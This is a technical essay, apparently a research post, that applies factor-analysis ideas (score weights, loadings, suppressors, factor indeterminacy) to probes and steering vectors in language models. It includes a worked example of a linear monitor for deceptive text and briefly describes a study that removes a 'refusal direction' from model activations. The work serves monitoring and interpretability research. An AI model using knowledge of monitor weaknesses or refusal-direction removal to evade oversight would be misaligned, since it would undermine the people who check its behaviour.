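Factor analysts have tested whether loadings or score weights are the better guide to computing a factor. Researchers often add up a few test items instead of using exact weights. They usually pick the items whose structure coefficients exceed a cut-off such as 0.30 or 0.40, and subtract those with negative coefficients, according to Oklahoma State University. They could instead pick the items with large score coefficients.

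*A comparison of factor scores under conditions of factor obliquity* (Grice, 2001) compared six ways of computing scores when factors correlate. Grice simulated populations from factor patterns in the psychological literature, drew samples from them, and used five criteria to check how well scoring rules from one sample worked in another. Simple sums of items with large score coefficients were generally better than sums based on pattern or structure coefficients. They also compared favourably with scores that used the full set of exact weights. Grice and Richard Harris had already found an advantage for score coefficients in 1998.

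The earlier example of verbal and spatial ability shows how structure coefficients can mislead a researcher who uses them to choose tests. For the verbal factor, the mixed test has a structure coefficient of 0.75 and the spatial test has one of 0.40. A researcher with a cut-off of 0.30 would add the two tests together. The sum correlates 0.64 with verbal ability and 0.87 with spatial ability, so it mainly measures spatial ability despite being labelled verbal. With the score weights, which are 0.80 and −0.08, the researcher would use the mixed test alone. That test correlates 0.75 with verbal ability, almost as highly as the best weighted sum does. The pattern coefficients, 0.50 and 0, would have led to the same choice, so the example is evidence only against structure coefficients, whereas Grice's simulations are also evidence against pattern coefficients.

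Simple sums also avoid the sampling error in exact weights. DiStefano and colleagues report a general belief that simple scores are more stable from one sample to the next, though Oklahoma State University is less sure that the difference is large. For probes, Grice's result suggests that knowing which coordinates should have large weights, and with which sign, may matter more than knowing the exact weights.

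### Three kinds of factor score

Even if a concept vector is a score weight, it could be the weight for more than one kind of score. Psychologists mostly use three kinds, and each does best on a different criterion.

*Regression scores* have the smallest average squared error and the highest correlation with the factor. This is partly because they pull every estimate towards the average, which is sensible when the tests are unreliable but makes the scores of people far from the average too moderate.

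*Bartlett scores* are the factor values that minimize the sum of a person's squared leftovers e, with each square divided by that leftover's unique variance. The weights are U⁻¹F(F'U⁻¹F)⁻¹. The scores are unbiased, so people with the same true value have scores that average to that value. The other factors don't affect a Bartlett score for one factor, although scores for different factors can still correlate because they share errors.

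*Anderson-Rubin scores* are for uncorrelated factors. They have variance 1 and no correlation with one another, which is convenient for using them together in a later analysis. But they are biased, and a score for one factor can correlate with another factor.

For the three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the methods give these results.

| Method | Weights | Average score of people with a true value of 2 | Mean squared error |
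|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.52, 0.32, 0.22 | 1.54 | 0.23 |
| Bartlett | 0.67, 0.42, 0.28 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Anderson-Rubin | 0.59, 0.36, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

With one factor, the three sets of weights are proportional, so all the methods rank people in the same order. With several factors, the weights can point in very different directions. In the verbal and spatial example, the regression weights for verbal ability are 0.80 and −0.08, but the Bartlett weights are 2.00 and −1.25. Spatial ability contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the Bartlett score through the mixed test and −1.25 × 0.8 = −1 through the spatial test, so its effect cancels. But the large weights amplify the errors in both tests, so the Bartlett score correlates only 0.62 with verbal ability, compared with 0.75 for the regression score.

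A probe trained only for accuracy is like a regression score. If truth and positive sentiment correlate in the training texts, positive sentiment will raise the probe's truth score. A researcher who wants a truth probe that ignores sentiment needs something like Bartlett weights, which will make more errors on texts like those in the training set. So the view doesn't determine a single vector until someone decides what the score is for.

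### The best linear detector

The standard probe for detecting a concept is the Fisher discriminant, w = S⁻¹d, up to scale. A probe with weights w separates the class averages by w'd, and its scores have a standard deviation of √(w'Sw) within each class. The Fisher discriminant maximizes the ratio of the separation to the standard deviation. With v = S^½w, this ratio is v'(S^−½d)/|v|, which is largest when v points in the same direction as S^−½d, and so when w points in the same direction as S⁻¹d.

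No other weighted sum has a better ratio than the Fisher score. If the activations in both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix S, no detector of any kind can outperform it. The logarithm of each density is then −½(h − μ)'S⁻¹(h − μ) plus a constant, where μ is the class average. Subtracting one class's log density from the other's cancels the h'S⁻¹h terms and leaves d'S⁻¹h plus a constant. The Fisher score therefore ranks inputs by how strongly their activations favour the concept. Sadeghi and Becker point out that no other score can then have a higher AUROC, the probability that a random input with the concept scores above a random input without it. If the two classes have different covariance matrices, the quadratic terms remain and a curved boundary does better.

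The mean difference is just as good only under narrow conditions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it has the same direction as the Fisher discriminant if the class covariances are equal and spherical, meaning that activations within each class vary equally in all directions. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89.

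### Why a coordinate without signal can deserve weight

Suppose one activation coordinate rises by 2 when a text is deceptive and by 0.8 per unit of formality, and also has random noise with variance 0.36. A second coordinate measures only formality, which has variance 1 and is unrelated to deception. The mean difference between deceptive and honest texts is (2, 0), so a monitor based on it uses only the first coordinate. The Fisher weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first keeps the mean difference at 2 and lowers the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.6.

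If both monitors have to catch 90 percent of deceptive texts, the mean-difference monitor raises a false alarm on 24 percent of honest texts and the Fisher monitor on 2 percent. Among 10,000 texts of which 100 are deceptive, each monitor catches 90 of the deceptive texts, but reviewers would also have to check about 2,340 false alarms from the mean-difference monitor and 200 from the Fisher monitor.

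Psychometricians call a variable a *suppressor* if it has no relation to the target but improves prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another variable. The formality coordinate is a suppressor, and so is the distractor channel in Haufe and colleagues' first example. The formality coordinate's weight of −0.8 is correct for a monitor, and setting it to zero because the coordinate contains no signal would increase false alarms almost twelvefold.

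### How common misleading weights are

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, suspected that the examples of Haufe and colleagues were special cases with a weak signal. They took a five-minute recording from electrodes inside the head of an epilepsy patient at rest and kept 38 good channels. They divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to one condition, so they knew which channels contained it. They varied the number of channels with the signal from 2 to 38 and the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 8.

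They then trained two classifiers on each version of the data. One was a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, and the other was a related method that favours using few channels. Channels without a signal rarely appeared among the ten with the largest weights, and only when the signal was weak. Testing each channel separately also wrongly selected some signal-free channels when the signal was strong.

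This is useful evidence that weights are often a reasonable guide to where a signal is, but it doesn't carry over easily to probes. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda didn't vary how strongly the noise correlates across channels, which is what creates suppressors, and they placed the signals without regard to those correlations. Their choice of classifier may also matter. Making a signal stronger multiplies d by a constant, which doesn't change the relative sizes of the Fisher weights S⁻¹d. In the deception example, the formality coordinate would still have 80 percent of the other coordinate's weight. With a support vector machine, however, the boundary depends less on the noise as the classes move apart, and the weights approach the mean difference. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also say that it is hard to know whether the weights are a safe guide for a given dataset.

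### Weights on new data

Because the Fisher weights depend on S, they can become wrong when the inputs change, even if the concept affects the network as before. Suppose that in a new set of texts the formality coordinate responds to something unrelated, such as quotation marks, while the deception coordinate varies as before. Subtracting 0.8 times the formality coordinate now adds noise. With thresholds set to catch 90 percent of deceptive texts, the old weights would falsely flag 39 percent of honest ones, while the mean difference would still falsely flag 24 percent.

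But a suppressor can also protect a probe. If the new texts are one unit more formal on average and everything else stays the same, the Fisher monitor's false alarm rate stays at 2 percent because it subtracts the extra formality. The monitor based on the mean difference counts formality as evidence of deception, so its false alarm rate rises from 24 to 53 percent. Fisher weights therefore work well when the amount of distraction changes, but badly when the relationship between the coordinates changes.

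Experiments with language models have had mixed results too. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary probes with probes that use an activation's similarity to a fixed set of reference examples. Both kinds were trained on the same labels from one set of mathematics problems, MATH, and tested on another, GSM8K, using the same language model. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 63.0 percent on GSM8K, and the probe with reference examples had 75.3 percent, so the activations must have contained usable information that the ordinary probe's weights missed. But on data about harmful requests and conversations, the two kinds scored about the same, at 78.3 and 77.9 percent.

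*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that monitoring probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. By contrast, *Legible Failures* (2026) found that probes trained to detect when a model mixes up which entity has which obligation still did better than the model's own confidence, with their weights fixed, when the test used new vocabulary, new distracting text or a new amount of interference. This held on all six models, with an average advantage of 0.100, and on five of the six when two of these changes were combined. These were controlled changes to a single artificial task, which is an easier test than moving to real conversations.

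None of these results shows that a loading would have made a better monitor on the new data. A mean difference can also transfer badly, because it includes whatever correlated with the concept in the old data.

### Too many coordinates for the data

Weights are also hard to estimate. Rencher advises having more cases in the smallest group than there are variables, and warns that otherwise the most important variables in one sample may look unimportant in the next. Probes are often trained on fewer examples than this. Sadeghi and Becker trained their sentiment probes on 1,000 reviews and held out another 1,000 for testing, but their activation vectors had several thousand coordinates. With so few examples, the estimate of S has no inverse, so S⁻¹d can't be computed from it.

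They therefore used (S + λI)⁻¹d, where the analyst chooses the penalty λ. A very large λ gives the mean difference. A very small λ gives the part of d in directions where the training examples didn't vary at all within a class, not the Fisher discriminant. The formula treats those directions as free of noise, though they may only look that way because the sample is small. The best detectors had λ near τ, the average variance per coordinate.

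However, the best λ also depended on the text, even when the concept and model were the same. The sentiment probe for the LLaMA model detected sentiment best at 3τ when the input was the first 120 words of a review. When the input was only the first 24 words and a short closing phrase, the best value was 32τ, which makes the probe much closer to the mean difference.

Logistic probes have a similar difficulty. With unlimited data from two Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix, a probe's weight vector has the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. But when there are fewer examples than coordinates and a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, the weight vector approaches the maximum-margin direction as the regularization penalty shrinks.

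If there are fewer training examples than coordinates, a researcher can add to the weight vector w any vector at right angles to all the training activations without changing a single training score. Many different weight vectors therefore give the same training scores, and only the penalty or the training method determines which one the researcher gets. This is awkward for the claim that a concept's meaning lies in its weights. Defenders of the view can reply that the concept is the score and that the individual weights don't matter, but they would then have to say for which inputs the score is supposed to be right, because those weight vectors can give different scores to a new input.

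## The view that a concept needs both vectors

On the third view, loadings and score weights are both lists of numbers but different kinds of object. A concept's loadings form a *displacement*, a step from one point in activation space to another. Its score weights form a *linear function*, which turns any activation vector into a number. Every concept has both, and neither can replace the other.

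*Interpreting canonical correlation analysis through biplots of structure correlations and weights* (ter Braak, 1990) uses both kinds of vector in one diagram. Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted sums of predictors that correlate as highly as possible with weighted sums of outcomes. The diagram has an arrow for each predictor, given by its weights, and an arrow for each outcome, given by its structure correlations. The dot product of a predictor's arrow and an outcome's arrow is the outcome's regression coefficient on that predictor.

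Let x be the predictors and s = W'x their scores, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The best linear prediction of the outcomes from the scores is then Ls, where L contains the covariances of the outcomes with the scores. Since s = W'x, the prediction equals LW'x, so LW' is the table of regression coefficients. A flat diagram can show only two scores, so it usually shows an approximation of this table.

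Suppose two predictors with variance 1 correlate 0.5, and an outcome with variance 1 rises by 0.6 per unit of the first and doesn't depend on the second. The best score is the first predictor, with weights (1, 0), and it correlates 0.6 with the outcome. Multiplying the weights by 0.6 gives the regression coefficients, (0.6, 0). Multiplying the predictors' structure correlations, (1, 0.5), by 0.6 gives their plain correlations with the outcome, (0.6, 0.3). Both diagrams are correct, but only the one that mixes weights and structure correlations shows that the second predictor adds nothing.

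An activation coordinate is an outcome when a researcher asks how a concept affects it, and a predictor when the researcher uses it to detect the concept.

### Changing the coordinates

The earlier argument from units rescaled a single coordinate, but it extends to any linear change of coordinates. Let M be an invertible matrix, and describe each activation vector by h̃ = Mh instead of h. If a concept adds a to h, it adds Ma to h̃, so the loading becomes Ma. To keep the score the same, the weights have to become M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. The score is then (M⁻ᵀw)'Mh = w'M⁻¹Mh = w'h, where a prime means a transpose. The number w'a, which is how much the score rises when the concept rises by one unit, also stays the same, but the angle between the loading and weight vectors can change.

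The earlier example of a deception monitor had the loading (2, 0) and the weights (1, −0.8), with formality in the second coordinate.

| Change of coordinates | Loading | Weights | w'a | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (1, −0.8) | 2 | 0.78 |
| Second coordinate times 10 | (2, 0) | (1, −0.08) | 2 | 1.00 |
| Second coordinate divided by 10 | (2, 0) | (1, −8) | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 times the second subtracted from the first | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.00 |

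A reported cosine of 0.12 between the probe and the steering vector would depend on the units of the formality coordinate as much as on the concept.

On a map, for example, a footpath is a displacement, and the contour lines show a function, height. Stretching the map from east to west doesn't change which contours the path crosses or how high it climbs, but a path that ran at right angles to the contours may no longer do so.

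Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that with two or more coordinates, no rule can turn weights into a displacement consistently under every M, except the useless rule that always returns zero. Some coordinate changes move points only to other points with the same score, so they leave the function w unchanged. But any nonzero displacement that a rule might assign to w is changed by at least one of them.

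### Choosing an inner product

A conversion rule therefore needs both w and an *inner product*, which defines lengths and angles. Any inner product on activation space can be written as u'Gv, where G is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. In ordinary Euclidean geometry, G = I.

Once G is fixed, a researcher can ask for the shortest displacement that raises the score by 1. The answer is

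δ = G⁻¹w/(w'G⁻¹w)

With G = I, δ points along w, which is what people assume when they add a probe's weights to an activation. With G = Σ⁻¹, δ = Σw/(w'Σw), which is the conversion formula of Haufe and colleagues for a single weight vector. Measured with Σ⁻¹, displacements are longer in directions where activations vary little, so the formula gives the least unusual displacement that raises the score by 1.

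In the deception example, the conversion gives (1, 0) when it uses the covariance within each class, and the Euclidean rule gives (0.61, −0.49). Both displacements raise the monitor's score by 1, but part of the increase from the Euclidean displacement comes from making the text look less formal.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for the right inner product at the last step of a language model. At that step, the model has an activation vector h for the text so far and a vector v for each word (strictly, each token) in its vocabulary. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(h'v).

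They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. If the concept has a linear representation on the output side, the differences between the paired word vectors all point in one direction, w. When the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are the inner product of h and the difference between their vectors, which is a positive multiple of w'h. So w is a set of score weights for h. Unlike a trained probe, it doesn't include concepts that merely correlate with gender in the texts.

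The input-side vector, a, is the change in h between texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". It must change the odds for gender without changing the odds for any freely varying concept, such as language. This means that w'a must be positive and z'a must be zero, where z is the vector of output-side weights for any such concept. With enough concepts to span the space, these conditions fix the direction of a, so the steering vector for gender depends on the weights of all the other concepts as well as on w.

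Training doesn't determine the angle between a and w. Multiplying every activation vector h by an invertible matrix M and every word vector v by M⁻ᵀ leaves h'v unchanged, so the probabilities, and therefore the training objective, stay the same.

Park, Choe and Veitch therefore also require that two concepts be at right angles if each can vary without changing the other. They call an inner product on the word vectors that meets this requirement a *causal inner product*. If K is its matrix, w'Kz = 0 for every such pair. The vector Kw then satisfies both conditions on a, so a = Kw up to scale.

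To find K without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that if someone picks a word from the vocabulary at random, its scores on two freely varying concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a woman. Let V be the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with every word counted equally. The assumption narrows K down but leaves as many free numbers as there are coordinates, which is 4,096 in LLaMA-2. The team has no principle for choosing them and sets them all to 1, which gives K = V⁻¹ and

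a = V⁻¹w

That free choice changes only the lengths of the displacements for a full set of 4,096 concepts that all vary freely, but it can change the direction for a concept that combines several of the 4,096. The assumption about random words matters more, because common words and rare fragments count equally in the vocabulary.

Here an inverse covariance matrix turns weights into a displacement, whereas in factor analysis it turns loadings into weights. The difference arises because V is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If words are the cases and their vectors are the measurements, w is a difference between averages, so it is a loading, and V⁻¹w has the same form as Thurstone's score weights. In activation space, the same formula corresponds to G = V, which makes the squared length of a displacement equal to the variance, across the vocabulary, of the changes it makes to h'v.

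### Tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

The team tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, with 4 to 63 word pairs for each. Twenty-two concepts came from a standard set of analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one was the difference between common and uncommon words. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words aligned with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The output-side vector for French versus Spanish also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the vector for gender didn't.

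The steering test used 15 texts that the model would have continued with "king". Adding the converted gender vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" and left the odds of "King" against "king" about the same. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five. Part of this result was guaranteed, because log odds are linear in h and so must change in proportion to the amount of the vector added. The test does provide evidence that the unwanted products z'a are close to zero.

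Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were close to orthogonal, while related concepts such as verb forms had larger inner products. The near-orthogonality is weak evidence because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a similar objection to a later extension to hierarchies, in which the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". It reports that such orthogonality appears "practically everywhere", including where it shouldn't.

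How much the choice of inner product matters depends on the model. In LLaMA-2, most freely varying concepts were nearly orthogonal under both the Euclidean and the causal inner product, though the Euclidean one gave the common-versus-uncommon concept a high similarity to many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal one still did.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the partial success of Euclidean geometry. Learning to predict words involves making the product of an input-side vector a and an output-side vector w large. Gradient descent does this by adding a little of w to a and a little of a to w at each step, so the two turn towards each other. The paper proves that the cosine between them approaches 1 in a simplified version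 of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine was 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2, the two vectors for the same concept were only somewhat better aligned than vectors for different concepts.

The explanation also qualifies the argument from coordinates. Gradient descent depends on M even though the training objective doesn't, because a gradient is a linear function, and adding it to the parameters as if it were a displacement assumes Euclidean geometry.

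### Beyond pairs of words

Truthfulness has no pair of words like "king" and "queen" for gender, and even that pair is ambiguous, since it could also stand for the difference between words with k and words with q. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, therefore start from pairs of contrasting prompts. They divide each difference in activations by its length and add up the results. In two LLaMA-2 chat models, measuring the lengths with the Euclidean inner product and with V gave nearly the same directions, and both were close to the ordinary mean difference.

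They attribute the agreement between the two inner products to V, which stretches most directions by similar amounts in these models. However, the inner product affects their formula only through the length by which they divide each difference. Even a very different V would change only how much weight each pair gets, so the agreement is a weak test of the geometry.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead changes coordinates so that the Euclidean inner product is the causal one and a and w coincide. It then defines an attribute's vector in those coordinates by requiring that a step along the vector leave the probabilities of other attributes unchanged.

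### Dual steering

The odds between "king" and "King" can stay fixed while their probabilities change, because other words can gain or lose probability. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) therefore choose an inner product based on the whole distribution over next words. They describe adding a probe to an activation as a "type mismatch", because a probe is a function and an activation isn't.

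A probe does have the right type to be added to a word vector. Let m(h) be the average word vector, weighted by the probabilities that the model predicts at h. *Dual steering* looks for the activation at which this average has moved along the probe:

m(h) = m(h₀) + tw

In the justification, the best activation with a given probe score is the one that changes the model's predictions least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new predictions from the old ones. The gradient of this divergence with respect to h is m(h) − m(h₀). At the minimum, no step that keeps the score fixed can reduce the divergence, so the gradient is a multiple of w.

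For small steps, the displacement is V(h)⁻¹w, where V(h) is the covariance of the word vectors weighted by the model's predicted probabilities at activation h. The inner product therefore changes with h. When h is zero, all words are equally likely and V(h) equals V, so the causal steering vector of Park, Choe and Veitch gives the direction of a small dual steering step from an activation of zero.

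A made-up model with three words shows the difference. The word vectors are (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (1, 1) for "friend", and the starting probabilities are 80, 10 and 10 percent. The gender probe is the "mother" vector minus the "father" vector, (1, 0). Adding it raises "mother" and "friend" equally. The causal inner product gives a displacement proportional to (2, −1), while dual steering changes direction as it proceeds.

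| Method | "Friend" when "father" and "mother" are equally likely | "Friend" when "mother" is 8 times as likely as "father" |
|---|---|---|
| Add the probe | 33% | 47% |
| Causal inner product | 15% | 10% |
| Dual steering | 10% | 10% |

The guarantee that off-target probabilities change as little as possible needs two assumptions. The first is that the probe gives the right concept probability at every activation, including those far from its training data. Park, Nief and colleagues call this assumption stringent. The second is that the model's predictions split neatly into the concept and everything else, which holds automatically here because the example has one pair and one neutral word.

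In practice, V(h) also has almost no variance in most directions when a model's predictions for the next few words are nearly certain, so it has no usable inverse. The team fixes this by adding 0.005 times the identity matrix to V(h), which brings back some Euclidean geometry where the predictions provide none.

They tested dual steering on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images, and at the last layer of Gemma-3-4B, using concepts such as the base form of a verb versus its third-person form and English versus French. Adding the probe and dual steering both pushed the target concept's probability close to 1, but dual steering preserved the other probabilities better. In one example, the text ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it from verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains".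 When they steered an image search from cats to dogs by adding the probe, a picture with both animals ranked first for part of the shift.

The team used two kinds of mean difference as probes, one between activations and one between average word vectors. Simply adding the first kind often kept the off-target divergence low as well, though the ranking of other words could still shift. This result fits the two-vector view especially well because a mean difference between activations is already a displacement and can be added to an activation without a mismatch.

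### A family of hypotheses

Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, distinguished by which representations count as the same. If two sets of activations differ only by a change of coordinates that is irrelevant under a given claim, that claim must be true of both or false of both. A claim is stronger if it continues to hold under more changes of coordinates.

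| Irrelevant changes | What they preserve | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Rank, and whether one subspace contains another | The space that several concept vectors span |
| Rotation, uniform rescaling and a shift | Angles as well | Cosines between concept vectors, leading principal components |
| Rotation and a shift | Lengths as well | The size of a steering vector, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error |

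On this account, a probe and a steering vector belong to different spaces. Comparing their directions by cosine requires assuming that angles between them are meaningful. Yao and colleagues show that adding a probe's raw weights to an activation also requires a fixed scale.

Their main example is a 2024 study of how language models refuse requests, in which Arditi and colleagues computed one mean difference between activations and used it in two ways. They added the vector to activations, where its length matters, and removed its direction from activations, where only the direction matters. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

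Removing a direction also uses one vector for both jobs that the third view separates. With r scaled to length 1, the operation is h − r(r'h). The r inside the brackets is a set of weights that measures refusal, and the r outside is a displacement that cancels it. A researcher with separate weights w and displacement a could use h − a(w'h)/(w'a) instead. This also brings the score to zero, and it needs no inner product, so it gives the same result in any coordinates.

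Where a researcher reads the activations also matters. In an attention layer, the product of a *query* vector and a *key* vector determines how strongly one token draws on another. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves these products unchanged, so the network computes the same function, but it can change the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses these cosines to choose which stored keys to discard. Two copies of a network that compute the same function could therefore discard different tokens.

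One objection is that training produces one particular network, and the angles in it are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that anyone who generalises from those angles should first check that the angles are stable across training runs.

### What could fix the inner product at middle layers

Most steering takes place at middle layers, where h doesn't multiply the word vectors directly. Neither Park paper extends its inner product to these layers.

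The network's design gives Euclidean geometry some support there. LLaMA and Gemma models divide the activation vector by a multiple of its Euclidean length before each attention or feed-forward block. An arbitrary M would change that length and so could change the network's output, while the weights of the next block can absorb a rotation. The coordinate argument is therefore weaker for these activations than for queries and keys. But this shows only that Euclidean lengths play a part in the computation, not that the shortest Euclidean displacement is the right way to change a concept.

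The argument for Σ⁻¹ is different. It converts weights w into the loading Σw, and this conversion works under every change of coordinates M. The change turns the covariance matrix into MΣMᵀ and the weights into M⁻ᵀw, so the new loading is (MΣMᵀ)M⁻ᵀw = MΣw, which is the old loading in the new coordinates. Yao and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because the conversion uses data as well as w.

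However, a covariance matrix from any other set of texts passes the same test. In the texts where the formality coordinate responds to quotation marks instead, the covariance matrix within each class is the identity, so converting the monitor's old weights leaves them at (1, −0.8), although deception still affects only the first coordinate. Σ⁻¹ is therefore a principled choice for finding how a *score* appears in a given set of texts, but only a convenient one for finding a concept's effect on the network.

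A third candidate for G is J'V(h)J, which carries the output geometry back to the middle layer. Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation vector with respect to the middle one. To a close approximation, a small displacement δ at the middle layer changes the predictions by ½δ'J'V(h)Jδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This candidate also gives the same inner products in any coordinates, and it reflects what the network does with an activation. But it differs for every input, leaves out differences that only affect later words, and assigns almost no length to displacements that have little effect on the output of the later layers. Inverting it would favour those displacements unless the researcher adds a penalty, and adding one means choosing another inner product.

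A researcher can avoid the problem by estimating the two vectors separately, using differences between activations for a and a probe for w. Neither definition needs an inner product, although a penalty on the probe's weights brings one in. Both estimates still come from how texts vary, and may not match what later layers read. Park, Choe and Veitch could take the network's own weights for gender from its word vectors because they worked at the last layer. Nobody can look up the corresponding weights at a middle layer, and they may differ from those of the most accurate probe.

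## The view that the data do not determine the factor

The three views so far differ on which vector stands for a concept, but all assume that there is one definite concept. A factor model doesn't guarantee this, because different sets of factor scores can fit the same model and data exactly. This is called factor indeterminacy, and psychometricians have argued since 1928 about whether it matters.

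### Wilson's objection

In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman explained the correlations among mental tests by a single general factor. The mathematician Edwin B. Wilson saw that the tests don't determine anyone's value on that factor. He tried to explain this to Spearman at a Harvard dinner, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow him. He then published the argument in 1928.

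In the earlier example of three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, each person supplies three scores. The model explains them with four numbers, the factor c and three leftovers:

h₁ = 0.8c + e₁
h₂ = 0.7c + e₂
h₃ = 0.6c + e₃

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so someone who scores one standard deviation above average on every test could have either of these sets of values, among many others.

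| | Factor | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1.54 | −0.23 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Version B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

In version A, this person is very able and did about as well as expected. In version B, the person is only a little above average and did better than expected on all three tests.

### How to construct another factor

A complete solution needs a factor value for every person, and the values must also have the variances and correlations that the model requires. Steiger gives a formula that always produces such a solution. For uncorrelated factors, it is

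c* = F'Σ⁻¹h + Qs

The first term is the regression score. In the second term, s contains one variable for each factor. These can be any variables that have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another and with h. Q is any matrix for which QQ' = I − F'Σ⁻¹F. Since F'Σ⁻¹F is the covariance matrix of the regression scores, Qs adds exactly the variance they lack.

The new factors c* and their leftovers, e* = h − Fc*, meet every condition of the model:

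- The covariance matrix of c* is F'Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹F + QQ', which equals I.
- The covariances of h with c* are ΣΣ⁻¹F = F, so the loadings are unchanged.
- The covariances of e* with c* are F − F = 0.
- The covariance matrix of e* is Σ − FF' = U, so the leftovers are still uncorrelated with one another.

None of these steps depends on what s is. In the three-test example Q is 0.48, so an analyst could toss a coin for each person, add 0.48 to the regression score for heads and subtract 0.48 for tails. The result would fit the tests exactly as well as the real ability does. This problem is separate from rotation, because F stays the same.

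Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that every valid factor has this form. If an analyst regresses any valid factor on h, the weights depend only on Σ and F, so the prediction is always F'Σ⁻¹h. The remainder is uncorrelated with h and has covariance matrix I − F'Σ⁻¹F. The real ability, if there is one, is therefore also the regression score plus a remainder that the analyst can't see. Johnson (2014) points out in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* that the theorem doesn't require the leftovers to be uncorrelated with one another. They only have to be uncorrelated with the factors and not be linear combinations of one another, so the theorem also covers activations, whose leftovers do correlate.

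The unseen remainder can matter for what a researcher concludes about people. Johnson compares two remainders that are consistent with the same test scores, one with a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution and one with a long tail on the high side. With the second, a small group of people has exceptionally high ability and no similar group has exceptionally low ability.

Johnson suggests using Chebyshev's inequality to bound the indeterminacy. The inequality says that for any distribution with a finite variance, at least 95 percent of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. In the three-test example, at least 95 percent of people then have a factor value within 2.16 of their regression score, whatever the remainder is. If the remainder were known to be normal, 95 percent would be within 0.95.

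### How far two valid factors can differ

Suppose there is one factor, and two valid versions of it are ĉ + r₁ and ĉ + r₂, where ĉ is the regression score. The variance of ĉ is R², its squared correlation with the factor, and each remainder has variance 1 − R². Since the remainders don't correlate with ĉ, the correlation between the two versions is R² plus the covariance of r₁ and r₂. That covariance is lowest when r₂ = −r₁, which in the coin example means swapping heads and tails. The lowest possible correlation is therefore

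R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

For the three tests, R² is 0.77, so two valid sets of factor values may correlate only 0.53. Each set would then account for 29 percent of the variance in the other. If the remainders of two sets are unrelated, the sets correlate 0.77.

If R² is below 0.5, the minimum is negative, so people who are high on one version can tend to be low on another. Johnson thinks this is a realistic possibility. Many correlations in research on human intelligence are between 0.3 and 0.6, and if R is in that range, the minimum is between −0.82 and −0.28.

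Peter Schönemann asked in 1971 how low the *average* correlation could be between two equivalent sets of uncorrelated factors, and *Some new results on factor indeterminacy* (Schönemann and Wang, 1972) continued the work. The average is easiest to work out if the leftovers count as factors too. The three-test example then has four factors, with R² values of 0.77 for the common factor and 0.59, 0.78 and 0.87 for the leftovers. Before rounding, these add up to exactly 3, the number of tests, so the average R² is 0.75 and the average minimum correlation is 0.5.

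### More tests of the same kind

Spearman replied to Wilson in 1929 that the tests at hand are only some of infinitely many that measure the same thing, and that all of them together would determine the factor. The formula for R² with one factor supports him: R² = t/(1 + t), where t is the sum of each test's squared loading divided by its unique variance. Every further test with a nonzero loading increases t and therefore R². If all the tests load 0.7, the figures are as follows.

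| Tests | R² | Minimum correlation between valid factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

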